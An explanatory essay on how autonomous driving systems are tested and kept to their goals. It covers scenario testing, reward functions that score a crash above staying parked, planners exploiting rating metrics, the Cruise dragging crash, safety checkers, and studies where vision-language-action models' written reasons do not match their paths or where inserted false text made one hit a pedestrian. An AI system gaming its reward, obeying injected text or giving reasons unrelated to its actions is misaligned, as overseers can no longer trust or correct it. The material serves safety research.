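In scenario-based testing, engineers test the car on a library of defined situations, mostly in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo builds such a library. The company draws scenarios from human crashes and near misses, its own test driving, and experts' knowledge of the system and its operating limits, then groups them by type of conflict and by the other party, such as a cyclist or a car.

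Chang and colleagues counted 3,232 feasible combinations of position and maneuver for just two other cars and one pedestrian. They selected 100 by repeatedly adding the scenario that differed most from those already chosen. Every scenario left out matched at least one selected scenario on at least five of seven attributes. They also used a language model to turn California collision reports into 27 near-accident scenarios.

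Each scenario gives ranges for details such as speeds and distances. A search program tries one set of values, scores the drive against the rulebook and uses the result to choose the next set. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple rule-based planner and a learned one had almost the same average violation score, 0.127 and 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1. In near-accident scenarios, also without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based planner scored 0.470 and the learned one 0.252. A test limited to common scenarios would have missed that difference. But the search is designed to find failures, so its results don't show how often either planner would fail on the road.

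To estimate that, testers weight each scenario by exposure, meaning how often a car meets it:

$$\text{crash rate}=\sum_i f_i\,p_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how often scenario $i$ occurs and $p_i$ is the chance that it ends in a crash. Suppose a car meets 5,000 cut-ins per million miles and crashes in one of every 100,000. It also meets 10 drivers running red lights and crashes in one of every 20. Cut-ins then add 0.05 crashes per million miles, while red-light runners add 0.5, although they are 500 times rarer. If red-light runners are really three times as common as the tester believes, the total is 1.55 crashes instead of 0.55. The estimate therefore depends heavily on data about rare events.

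Waymo compares its car with a reference driver, a model of a competent, attentive human, in each group of scenarios, so good results with other cars cannot hide bad results with cyclists. It does not use exposure weights in this program because it is not trying to estimate a crash rate.

### Comparing the car with a reference driver

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses a model of a competent driver to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 meters per second squared.

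Suppose a car traveling at 20 meters per second meets a vehicle that cuts in at a steady 15. In the model, the car closes the gap by about 5.8 meters before it starts to brake and by another 3 meters before the speeds match. It avoids a collision if the gap was at least about 9 meters when the danger became apparent. If an ADS crashes when that initial gap was 12 meters, the crash was preventable and counts against it, but a crash from an initial gap of 7 meters does not.

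This model does nothing until it recognizes danger and then brakes hard. A careful human might slow down earlier, when the other vehicle drifts toward the lane line, so an ADS can match the model and still drive less defensively than a good driver. The result also depends on how testers describe the scenario, such as whether they define a cut-in by its duration or by the vehicle's sideways speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the regulation's three scenario types and found that the effect of such choices depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria.

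Waymo's reference driver, NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is a model of a driver who is never drunk, drowsy or looking away, a standard no real driver can meet. In each scenario, Waymo tests the model braking and swerving to either side and uses whichever response gives the best outcome, whereas a human would have to choose without knowing the results. Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as NIEON in each group of scenarios, but not in every variation of every scenario.

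In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues placed NIEON and Waymo's system in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, each as the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

Waymo built the model, reconstructed the crashes and tested its own software, so an independent replication would be valuable. The method also covers only part of the decision layer. Kusano and colleagues restrict it to conflicts that other road users start and exclude failures such as a broken sensor, so a car could do very well on the test and still drive into a closed freeway lane.

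### Replay and closed-loop tests

In a replay test, also called an open-loop test, a planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path. Testers measure how far the path is from the one the human driver took and whether following it would have caused a collision. The proposed path does not change the recording, so if the planner brakes late, the next frame still shows the view from a car that braked on time. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the planner directs and produces the new view. Other simulated road users can also react if the designers programmed them to.

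Bench2Drive is a widely used closed-loop benchmark. According to *VLGA* (2026), it has 220 routes in 12 simulated towns and tests merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Its driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for violations, and its success rate is the share of routes completed successfully.

Replay results can be a poor guide to closed-loop results. *KnowVal* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists UniAD, an end-to-end model, with an average collision rate of 0.31% in replay on nuScenes. UniAD's success rate on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive was 16%. AD-MLP, which plans from the car's own recent motion without cameras or lidar, matched much more elaborate systems in replay but completed no Bench2Drive route successfully. One reason may be that most planning tasks in nuScenes involve going straight (*GraphWorld*,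 2026).

The newer models in the same comparison did much better. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, succeeded on 67% of the routes, and the version with KnowVal added succeeded on 69%, which means it still failed on nearly a third.

Closed-loop scores can also mislead. *GraphPilot* (2025) describes a model that had the best score for avoiding violations partly because it covered only 48% of its routes and often ran out of time. Results may not transfer even between simulated towns. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) tested an existing model on training routes in one town and validation routes in another, where its rate of collisions with other vehicles was notably higher, at 1.63 per kilometer.

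There is little direct evidence on how well these benchmarks predict real-world crashes, because most of the models tested on them are research systems with no record of driving on real roads. Waymo checks its simulations against test-track runs and builds many of the simulations from recorded sensor data, so that the perception software receives realistic noise.

Simulators that learn from recordings can also predict too few crashes, because crashes are rare in ordinary footage. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave scenes from real accidents to two learned models that predict how a scene will continue. Although a collision was imminent, the models produced one in only 9% and 12% of their predicted futures. A planner tested in such a simulator could look safe because the simulator rarely shows the consequences of a bad decision. The paper's own model produced a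 collision in 86% of futures that began half a second before a real collision, and in 8% of futures from similar-looking scenes without an accident.

### KnowVal and learned values

KnowVal combines a planner with a library of traffic laws, defensive-driving advice, driver interviews and moral guidelines. At each step, software describes the scene in words and retrieves the 16 most relevant entries. The planner proposes 20 paths and predicts what would follow from each. A trained value model then gives path $i$ a score $s_{i,j}$ from −1 to 1 for its compliance with entry $j$, and the system chooses the path with the highest weighted average:

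$$\text{Score}_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{16}0.7^{\,j-1}s_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}0.7^{\,j-1}}.$$

The first entry gets about 30% of the weight and the ninth about 1.7%. Unlike a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance, this formula ranks entries by relevance to the scene, so several minor rules can outweigh a serious one. Slides by Xia and colleagues show a scene with a puddle and a pedestrian less than three meters ahead. The first retrieved entry is about driving slowly through puddles, and yielding to pedestrians is ninth, just below advice to read the owner's manual. If the slide lists the entries in ranked order, the ninth entry would penalize a path very little for failing to yield.

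To train the value model, Xia and colleagues assembled 160,000 pairs, each matching a path with a piece of knowledge. A vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored the pairs and people reviewed the scores for apparent errors, although the paper calls the result a human-preference dataset. The researchers instructed Qwen-VL-Max to give 1.0, the score for perfect compliance, to rules that do not apply to the scene, even though the paper defines 0 as irrelevance. A high score therefore may not mean that the path satisfied many relevant rules.

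Adding KnowVal to the planner HENet++ lowered its average collision rate on nuScenes from 0.05% to 0.03% under one common measure and from 0.13% to 0.12% under another. The larger drop amounts to roughly one fewer collision across about 6,000 test samples. The drop was clearer for GenAD, a weaker planner, whose rate fell from 0.43% to 0.33% under the second measure. On Bench2Drive, the gain over SimLingo corresponds to about four more successful routes out of 220.

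Other researchers combine knowledge and values differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives ten principles, including righteousness and respect, from 131 Confucian classics. A language model extracted 40 candidate keywords and people screened and merged them, so the principles depend on their judgment as well as the texts. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) uses an explicit ranking of rules to check whether a neural network's planned path is safe, legal and socially desirable. A reviewer can read and dispute such a ranking more easily than the weights of a value model.

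KnowVal's benchmark gains are also weak evidence that its values are better, because the benchmarks hardly measure values. Xia and colleagues show that their system slows down to avoid splashing a pedestrian and does not overtake across a solid line in a tunnel, unlike the planners they compared it with. They acknowledge that improper driving like the other planners' does not affect standard measures such as the collision rate or the driving score.

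## What keeps the system to the goals people set for it?

KnowVal's planner picks the path with the highest score, so its behavior depends on what the score rewards. A car can pursue its goal skillfully and still do something nobody wanted, like the hypothetical car that sped because a dispatcher told it to make up lost time. Engineers guard against this with intent constraints, which set what goals the system may pursue, whose instructions it may follow, and when it must give up the trip. Each kind of constraint needs its own tests, because a car with a well-chosen goal can still obey the wrong person, or obey the right people and still drive into a flood.

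### Rewards that favor a crash

Developers train many planners with reinforcement learning. The planner tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores each step. Training adjusts the planner to earn a higher total score. A developer might add points for progress and subtract them for collisions, and the balance between the two determines how much risk the car will take to make progress.

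Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used this method and examined ten of them in detail. They compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven gave the car that crashed the higher total, although one of the seven was for a racing video game.

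The reward function published with the CARLA simulator had an extremely small penalty for collisions. Each meter of progress earned 1 point, while a collision with the maximum damage subtracted 0.00002 points, the equivalent of 0.02 millimeters of progress. A collision also ended the drive, so the car could earn no more points, but a car that stayed parked earned no points either.

For the two functions that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked scored better. If $p$ is the chance of finishing the trip, the two choices are equal when

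$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

One function, for crossing an intersection, subtracted 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and added 1 point for getting across. A successful four-second crossing therefore totals 0.8, a crash halfway totals −10.1, and waiting for the 20-second time limit totals −1. This gives

$$p = \frac{-1+10.1}{0.8+10.1} \approx 0.835.$$

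Driving scores better than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. The crossing is about 20 meters long, so that limit is one crash every 110 meters. Under the other, stricter function, the limit was one crash per kilometer. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is still 2,000 times the rate at which drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States.

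A realistic penalty for crashing would be very large. If finishing a 10-kilometer trip earns 1 point and staying parked earns 0, the penalty must be about 100,000 points for parking to score better than driving whenever a car crashes more than once per million kilometers. An untrained system given such a penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues say developers can instead start with a system that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value during training.

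Thirteen of the 19 papers also used rewards based on driving habits instead of outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove. This does not show how the car would drive in situations they had not tried.

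These were research systems from 2017 to 2020, so the results don't show which reward functions today's commercial cars use. But the parked-car test takes little effort, and a reviewer can apply it to any reward function before anyone trains a car with it.

### Learning the goal from people

Developers can also show people pairs of drives, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The usual method assumes that if drives A and B have total rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

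$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}.$$

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) scores how well a reward function agrees with people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, all divided by the number of pairs. A function that agrees on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. Eleven specialists used different feedback to tune a reward function for a simulated moon lander. The landers reached the pad in 63% of runs for the six who saw this score and in 20% for the five who did not. Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximize the score. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, those models captured people's preferred driving styles more distinctly than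 models trained with the usual method did.

In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo published human ratings of possible paths through real, rare driving situations. Trained raters scored three five-second paths in each situation from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A planner's path gets the score of the rated path it resembles, with a deduction if the match is poor. Among 19 competing planners, this score was only mildly related to how closely a planner's path matched the one the car had actually driven.

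The scoring scheme has some of the weaknesses that Knox and colleagues found in handwritten rewards. One unsafe act loses as many points as one instance of needless braking and one inefficiency combined, unless the rater chooses to deduct more. The planner's score never falls below 4, so it cannot distinguish a bad path from a disastrous one.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, used these ratings as a reward and found two ways for a planner to exploit them. The official score checks a path only at three and five seconds, so the path can wander in between. It also counts only the best match among the rated paths, so a planner can specialize in whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. For training, they instead checked the path every second and combined the rated paths using fixed weights. The official score on 100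 scenes kept out of training rose from about 7.7 to 8.2, slightly above the 8.13 that the human-driven paths scored. On the full set of 438 scenes, most of them used in training, the score rose by about 1.3 points, compared with about 0.5 on the 100 scenes, so much of the gain did not carry over to new scenes.

Ratings also depend on what the raters believe. In a simulated driving experiment, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about a car's abilities significantly changed which of two legal drives they preferred. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that the instructions given to raters matter too, and that training on a reward may fit a planner to the metric's thresholds.

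*Improving While Deployed* (2026) instead uses the moments when a human driver takes over, treating the six seconds of driving before each takeover as an example to avoid. But people sometimes take over out of impatience, and they can overlook a danger. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the handwritten reward and uses people's preferences to correct it only where it scores bad behavior too highly. This seems the easiest approach to audit, because a reviewer can compare the reward before and after each correction. A learned reward should still have to pass the parked-car test.

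### Whose instructions count

A driverless car may receive instructions from a passenger, remote staff, a police officer and the road signs, all within one minute. A single ranking of these sources would not work well. An officer outranks a passenger at a closed intersection but has no say in where the passenger goes for dinner. A developer can instead define what each source may decide:

| Source | May decide | May not decide |
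|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The destination, and whether to end the trip early | To break a traffic rule, or to stop where that endangers others |
| Remote staff | How to get around a blockage, and answers to the car's questions | To exceed the speed limit or drive into an obstacle |
| Police and others authorized to direct traffic | To stop, detour or pass a red light | To drive into a person or an obstacle |
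| Signs and signals | The rules that apply by default | To cancel an officer's direction |

The car then follows an instruction only if it passes four checks:

$$\text{follow}\;\Leftrightarrow\;\text{genuine}\wedge\text{permitted}\wedge\text{safe}\wedge\neg\,\text{overruled}.$$

The dispatcher's order to make up lost time was genuine, but the car should refuse it because the table does not permit remote staff to raise the speed limit. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of an interface for remote staff, gives a similar example in which a car should not comply when an operator guides it toward a wall. In other situations the operator should be able to override the car, so "safe" needs a narrow definition. If every small doubt made an order unsafe, nobody could direct the car out of a difficult spot.

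The four sources of orders form six pairs. For each pair, testers can have one source order the car to go while the other orders it to stop, then swap the orders, which gives 12 basic tests. They should write down the right response beforehand and record which of the four checks the car got wrong. Further tests can use expired orders and orders from people with no authority, such as a bystander in a bright vest. Testers should also include written commands, because text in the scene can mislead driving models built on language models.

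It is hard to check on the street whether an order is genuine. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that human drivers recognize authority from uniforms, gestures, barricades and eye contact. It lists a 2022 incident in which San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car for driving at night without headlights. The car moved forward after the officer walked away, then stopped again. Waymo's recall over hand signals also began with a lost instruction from an officer.

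Officers can also contact the operating company, but this takes time they may not have. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) proposes that a fleet manager handle general inquiries and forward requests about driving to the remote operator responsible for the car. Testers should time this handover, because even a correct answer is of little use to an ambulance crew if it takes three minutes to arrive.

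### When the car must give up the trip

To enforce operating limits, engineers first express each one as something the car can measure, such as visibility or water depth. A monitor compares the current value with the limit and has to act early enough for the car to reach a safe place to stop. Suppose the limit is 100 meters of visibility, fog is reducing visibility by 1 meter every second, and the car needs 60 seconds to reach a safe place to stop. The monitor must act when visibility falls to 160 meters.

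On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away without injuring anyone. Perception had worked, but the detection did not lead to a stop, and the recall report does not explain why.

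Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. As an interim remedy, it changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These limits depend on a forecast, so they would not help if a water main burst on a dry day. In that case, the car itself has to detect the deep water and stop. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed its recall report.

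A car that gives up its trip and reaches a minimal risk condition can still stop in a dangerous place. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. They also describe a car that stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance. A test of the stopping maneuver therefore has to record whether the car stops, where it stops, and whom it blocks.

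### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the street while trying to pull over. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both.

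At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman began crossing on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane first, and during those 2.6 seconds the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be gone before it arrived.

Oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise car's forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility. In the table, time zero is the moment the Cruise car hit her.

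| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 meters ahead. Braking now would avoid her completely. |
| −0.41 | The car's collision checker predicts an impact. |
| −0.25 | The car sends steering and braking commands. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
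| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with the woman underneath. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 meters (20 feet), at up to 7.7 mph. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and begun the maneuver meant to reach a minimal risk condition. A mapping error contributed, and the car was already in the lane next to the curb. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person's. If its wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her as far as 30 meters. She survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

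Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He says no car should move after a collision until the system has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have led the company to favor pulling over quickly. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. According to NHTSA, the company said the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

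More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators the next day. Staff played or tried to play the full video in the meetings, but connection problems probably disrupted playback in three of them, and nobody pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise intended to mislead them.

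Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise released the technical analysis with heavy redactions. The timing of the crash is based on recorded vehicle data, so it is probably more reliable than the account of what executives intended.

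### A simple checker for a complex planner

Nobody can test every path that a large learned planner might propose. Engineers can, however, put a much smaller program, called a checker, between the planner and the brakes. At each step the planner proposes a path, and the checker accepts it only if the car could still stop afterward. For a stationary obstacle, the condition is

$$g \;\ge\; vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}+m,$$

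where $g$ is the clear distance ahead and $v$ the speed, both at the end of the next planning step, $t$ is the delay before the brakes bite, $b$ is the braking that the car can rely on, and $m$ is a safety margin. At 15 meters per second (34 mph), with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking of 6 meters per second squared and a margin of 2 meters, the car needs

$$4.5+18.75+2 = 25.25 \text{ meters}.$$

If a path leaves 30 meters clear, the checker accepts it and stores a plan for stopping within that distance. If the next path would leave only 25 meters, the checker rejects it and the car carries out the stored plan. The car therefore always has a stopping plan that the checker approved while there was enough room. Because the checker is only a few lines of arithmetic, engineers can prove this for every speed and whatever path the planner proposes. Moving traffic requires a longer formula, such as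 the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

The same program can enforce other intent constraints. For example, it could reject any path that would take the vehicle above 20 mph on the invented street, whatever the dispatcher ordered, as long as the program had the current speed limit.

More cautious braking assumptions require the car to drive more slowly. If engineers assume the car brakes at 4 meters per second squared on a wet road, the required distance at 15 meters per second grows to about 35 meters. With only 30 clear meters, the car has to slow to about 31 mph, compared with 37 mph under the original assumption.

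False stops are a more serious drawback. Suppose a checker prevents one serious crash per million miles but also brakes hard for no reason 1,000 times over the same distance. If more than one in 1,000 of those false stops causes an equally serious crash, for instance because a truck is following too closely, the checker does more harm than good. Engineers can reduce false stops by having the planner stay well within the checker's limits, so that the checker rarely has to act.

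The proof also assumes that $g$ is correct. At 20 mph, the car in the example needs about 11 meters to meet this condition. The woman is 12 meters ahead, so a checker that received her true position would soon trigger the brakes. But suppose perception merges her with the van and reports 60 clear meters. If the checker uses the same list of objects as the planner, it accepts the path and the car hits her. The error is in the list rather than the checker's arithmetic, so a second or third checker using the same list would also accept the path.

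The Cruise car had a collision checker, but it predicted the impact only 0.41 seconds beforehand. At 18.6 mph, the car covers 3.4 meters in that time and needs nearly 5 meters to stop, even if it immediately brakes at 7 meters per second squared. The software had intermittently lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, and the car braked because it detected something in the space ahead. Later, while dragging her underneath, the car stopped because it detected wheel slip, which did not depend on the software recognizing a person.

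A checker therefore needs some information that the planner does not use, such as raw laser returns or the forces on the wheels. Raw returns also include spray and exhaust steam, so a checker that uses them causes more false stops. To test whether the checker is independent, engineers can delete the woman from the object list in a simulation, leave the raw sensor data unchanged, and see whether the car still brakes.

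## Can the layers still be checked when one network does the whole job?

Some end-to-end models have no object list, so engineers cannot test a checker by deleting a person from it.

### Three designs

In a car with separate modules, the planner uses objects, forecasts and map data from earlier modules. Testers can read and change this information, and compare it with the real road.

Other developers train one network end to end but have it produce intermediate outputs that people can read. UniAD (2023), an early example, tracks objects, maps the road, forecasts motion, predicts which space will be occupied and plans a path. Its parts exchange learned vectors called queries, which the network also uses to produce readable boxes and lanes. According to *GraphAD* (2024), developers added these intermediate tasks for transparency because some early networks had predicted a path without them.

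The most direct networks turn camera pixels into a path without producing an object list. Some are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a language model and can also take instructions or output written reasons for the path.

| Layer | Separate modules | End-to-end with readable outputs | Straight from pixels to a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Recordings and object labels | Recordings, object labels and the paths drivers took | Recordings and the paths drivers took |
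| Perception | The object list that the planner uses | An object list, but the planner uses the queries | Nothing directly |
| Rules | Stored limits, programmed rules and the path | Mostly the path | Only the path |
| Decisions | Forecasts and the path | Forecasts and the path | Only the path |
| Intent | Commands and the car's response | Commands and the car's response | Commands, including free text in some VLAs, and the car's response |

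In the van example, testers of a modular car would find the van but not the woman on the list of detected objects. In a car like UniAD, they might find her on the list and still get a path that runs into her. If the network outputs a path directly, they would learn only that the car did not slow down, which is consistent with all five causes.

### Errors at the joints

Developers who favor integration argue that modules lose information when they pass their output to one another. A detector that is only 40% confident about a pedestrian may leave her off its list of objects, so the planner never receives that evidence. Small errors also build up from one module to the next. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a single trainable system as a way to reduce both problems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further toward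 integration than Waymo.

Safety engineers object that the interfaces between modules are also where they can catch errors. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter standards favor the company with the longest record.

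The Tempe crash supports both sides. Uber's software discarded the victim's movement history whenever it changed her classification, an error that a network trained as a whole might have avoided. But investigators could trace the error because the software had a separate classification step.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that developers can train a network end to end and still keep explicit interfaces, such as lane maps and uncertainty estimates. These help a tester only if they reflect what determines the vehicle's path.

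### Extra outputs trained alongside the path

A common way to get readable outputs is to train the network on two kinds of error at once. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the combined error as

$$L = L_{\text{perception}}+\beta L_{\text{planning}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the path. There can be a small cost in perception. The developers of *DualAD* (2024) found that their network perceived objects slightly less accurately when they trained it for prediction and planning as well. Some developers also drop the extra outputs after training. ParaDrive keeps only its planner at run time, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), which leaves a runtime monitor without an object list.

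Some evidence suggests that the path depends on the features behind these outputs. In a test reported in *CausalVAD* (2026), researchers disturbed what VAD, a network similar to UniAD, had encoded about other road users. The collision rate of VAD's planned paths rose from 0.44% to as much as 1.87%.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, looked at individual objects. They removed one detected object $i$ at a time from the set $Q$ that a network called SparseDrive was using, and measured how far the planned path $f$ moved:

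$$r_i=\lVert f(Q)-f(Q\setminus i)\rVert.$$

They then used each object's position, speed and class to judge whether it could physically affect the car. Relevant objects moved the path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But in some frames, the most influential irrelevant object moved it as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed standard path-accuracy scores by less than 0.1 meters, so the problem would not have shown up in those scores.

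The geometry test treats a stationary object outside the car's path as irrelevant, so a planner could wrongly fail the audit for slowing down beside a parked van in case someone is behind it.

### Probes of internal states

When a network has no readable outputs, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided the area around the car into 64 cells and trained probes to tell which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. It also ran the same probes on the raw input for comparison, because a probe can learn to make a prediction that the network never made.

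The probes could extract more information about other vehicles from the networks than from the raw input. In near-collisions, however, the information about the critical vehicle appeared too late. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed surrounding vehicles at random, although this should have made driving easier.

Jeon and colleagues then changed the network's internal activity to correct a wrong prediction about another vehicle, and the car's plan shifted toward a safer path. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the prediction influenced the plan. But they read the new plan with another probe, so the result does not show that a car would have avoided a crash.

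A probe could also serve as a runtime monitor. *SRP* (2026) describes an alarm that learns from recorded driving failures and reads a network's internal representations of other road users, the car and the map. The alarm gives one general warning, so engineers would still have to find which layer failed.

### Written reasons

A VLA may write "slow down for the pedestrian" before it produces a path, but this text may not be direct evidence about its decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some designs produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features, so the text need not influence the path.

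In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's open VLA model, on 200 samples. Further training with reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

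Testers can replace the text and see whether the path changes. *ORION* (2025) introduced a VLA of the same name and credits it with "surprising interpretability". In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ORION in CARLA, the simulator that had supplied its training data. ORION's action was consistent with its text 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, whether the text called for speeding up, holding speed or slowing down.

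The researchers then shuffled the words of a text that had made ORION brake. The scrambled version shortened the planned path by 0.43 meters, almost the same as the original's 0.44. A text that just repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 meters. ORION's reasons and actions had matched because both responded to the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved differently in the same study. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text saying there was a car ahead on a road that was actually empty, the model braked and had traveled 20 meters less than usual after 5.9 seconds. When they inserted text saying the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials, although it always stopped without the false text. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Reasoning that influences the path is more useful to an investigator, but it can cause a crash when it is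 wrong.

Other tests found a weaker link between the model's reasoning and its path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings of real driving. Changing the meaning of the model's text moved its path only 14% to 19% as much as blanking its cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave the model contradictory reasons in one scene, and the path did not change.

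The simulator probably explains part of the difference. Alpamayo learned from real footage, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely more on the text, so they treat the size of their effects as an upper bound. But a single scene is too little evidence that the text never matters.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car's path matched its text. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for a model called AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5. Yet deleting the text changed AutoVLA's path more than altering the text's meaning did, so close agreement was again poor evidence that the reasons determined the path.

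The figure for Alpamayo may be too low, because the test checked only which side the path ended on. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which the text called for a nudge to the left around a trash bin and the path ended 6.6 meters to the right. But the road curved right, and the car had moved left relative to the lane, as stated.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum judged 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand. A third were unreliable, mostly because the images did not support them. In 26 of the 100 cases where the reason was reliable, the path did not follow it. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch between reason and path is a useful warning sign.

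Their best monitor used a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to compare the text with the path and the lane. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple two-second following-distance check flagged four of the unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms. But people had removed the unreliable reasons before the test, which nobody could do in a moving car.

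### A separate channel for checking

A separate perception channel can show whether the network's chosen path would hit something, but not why the network chose it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer, itself based on AI, that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

It is unclear how independent the checker's information is from the driving model's. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that generates the car's paths and also produces signals for validating them, so the same errors could affect both. Neither account reports how often the driving model and the checker miss the same object.

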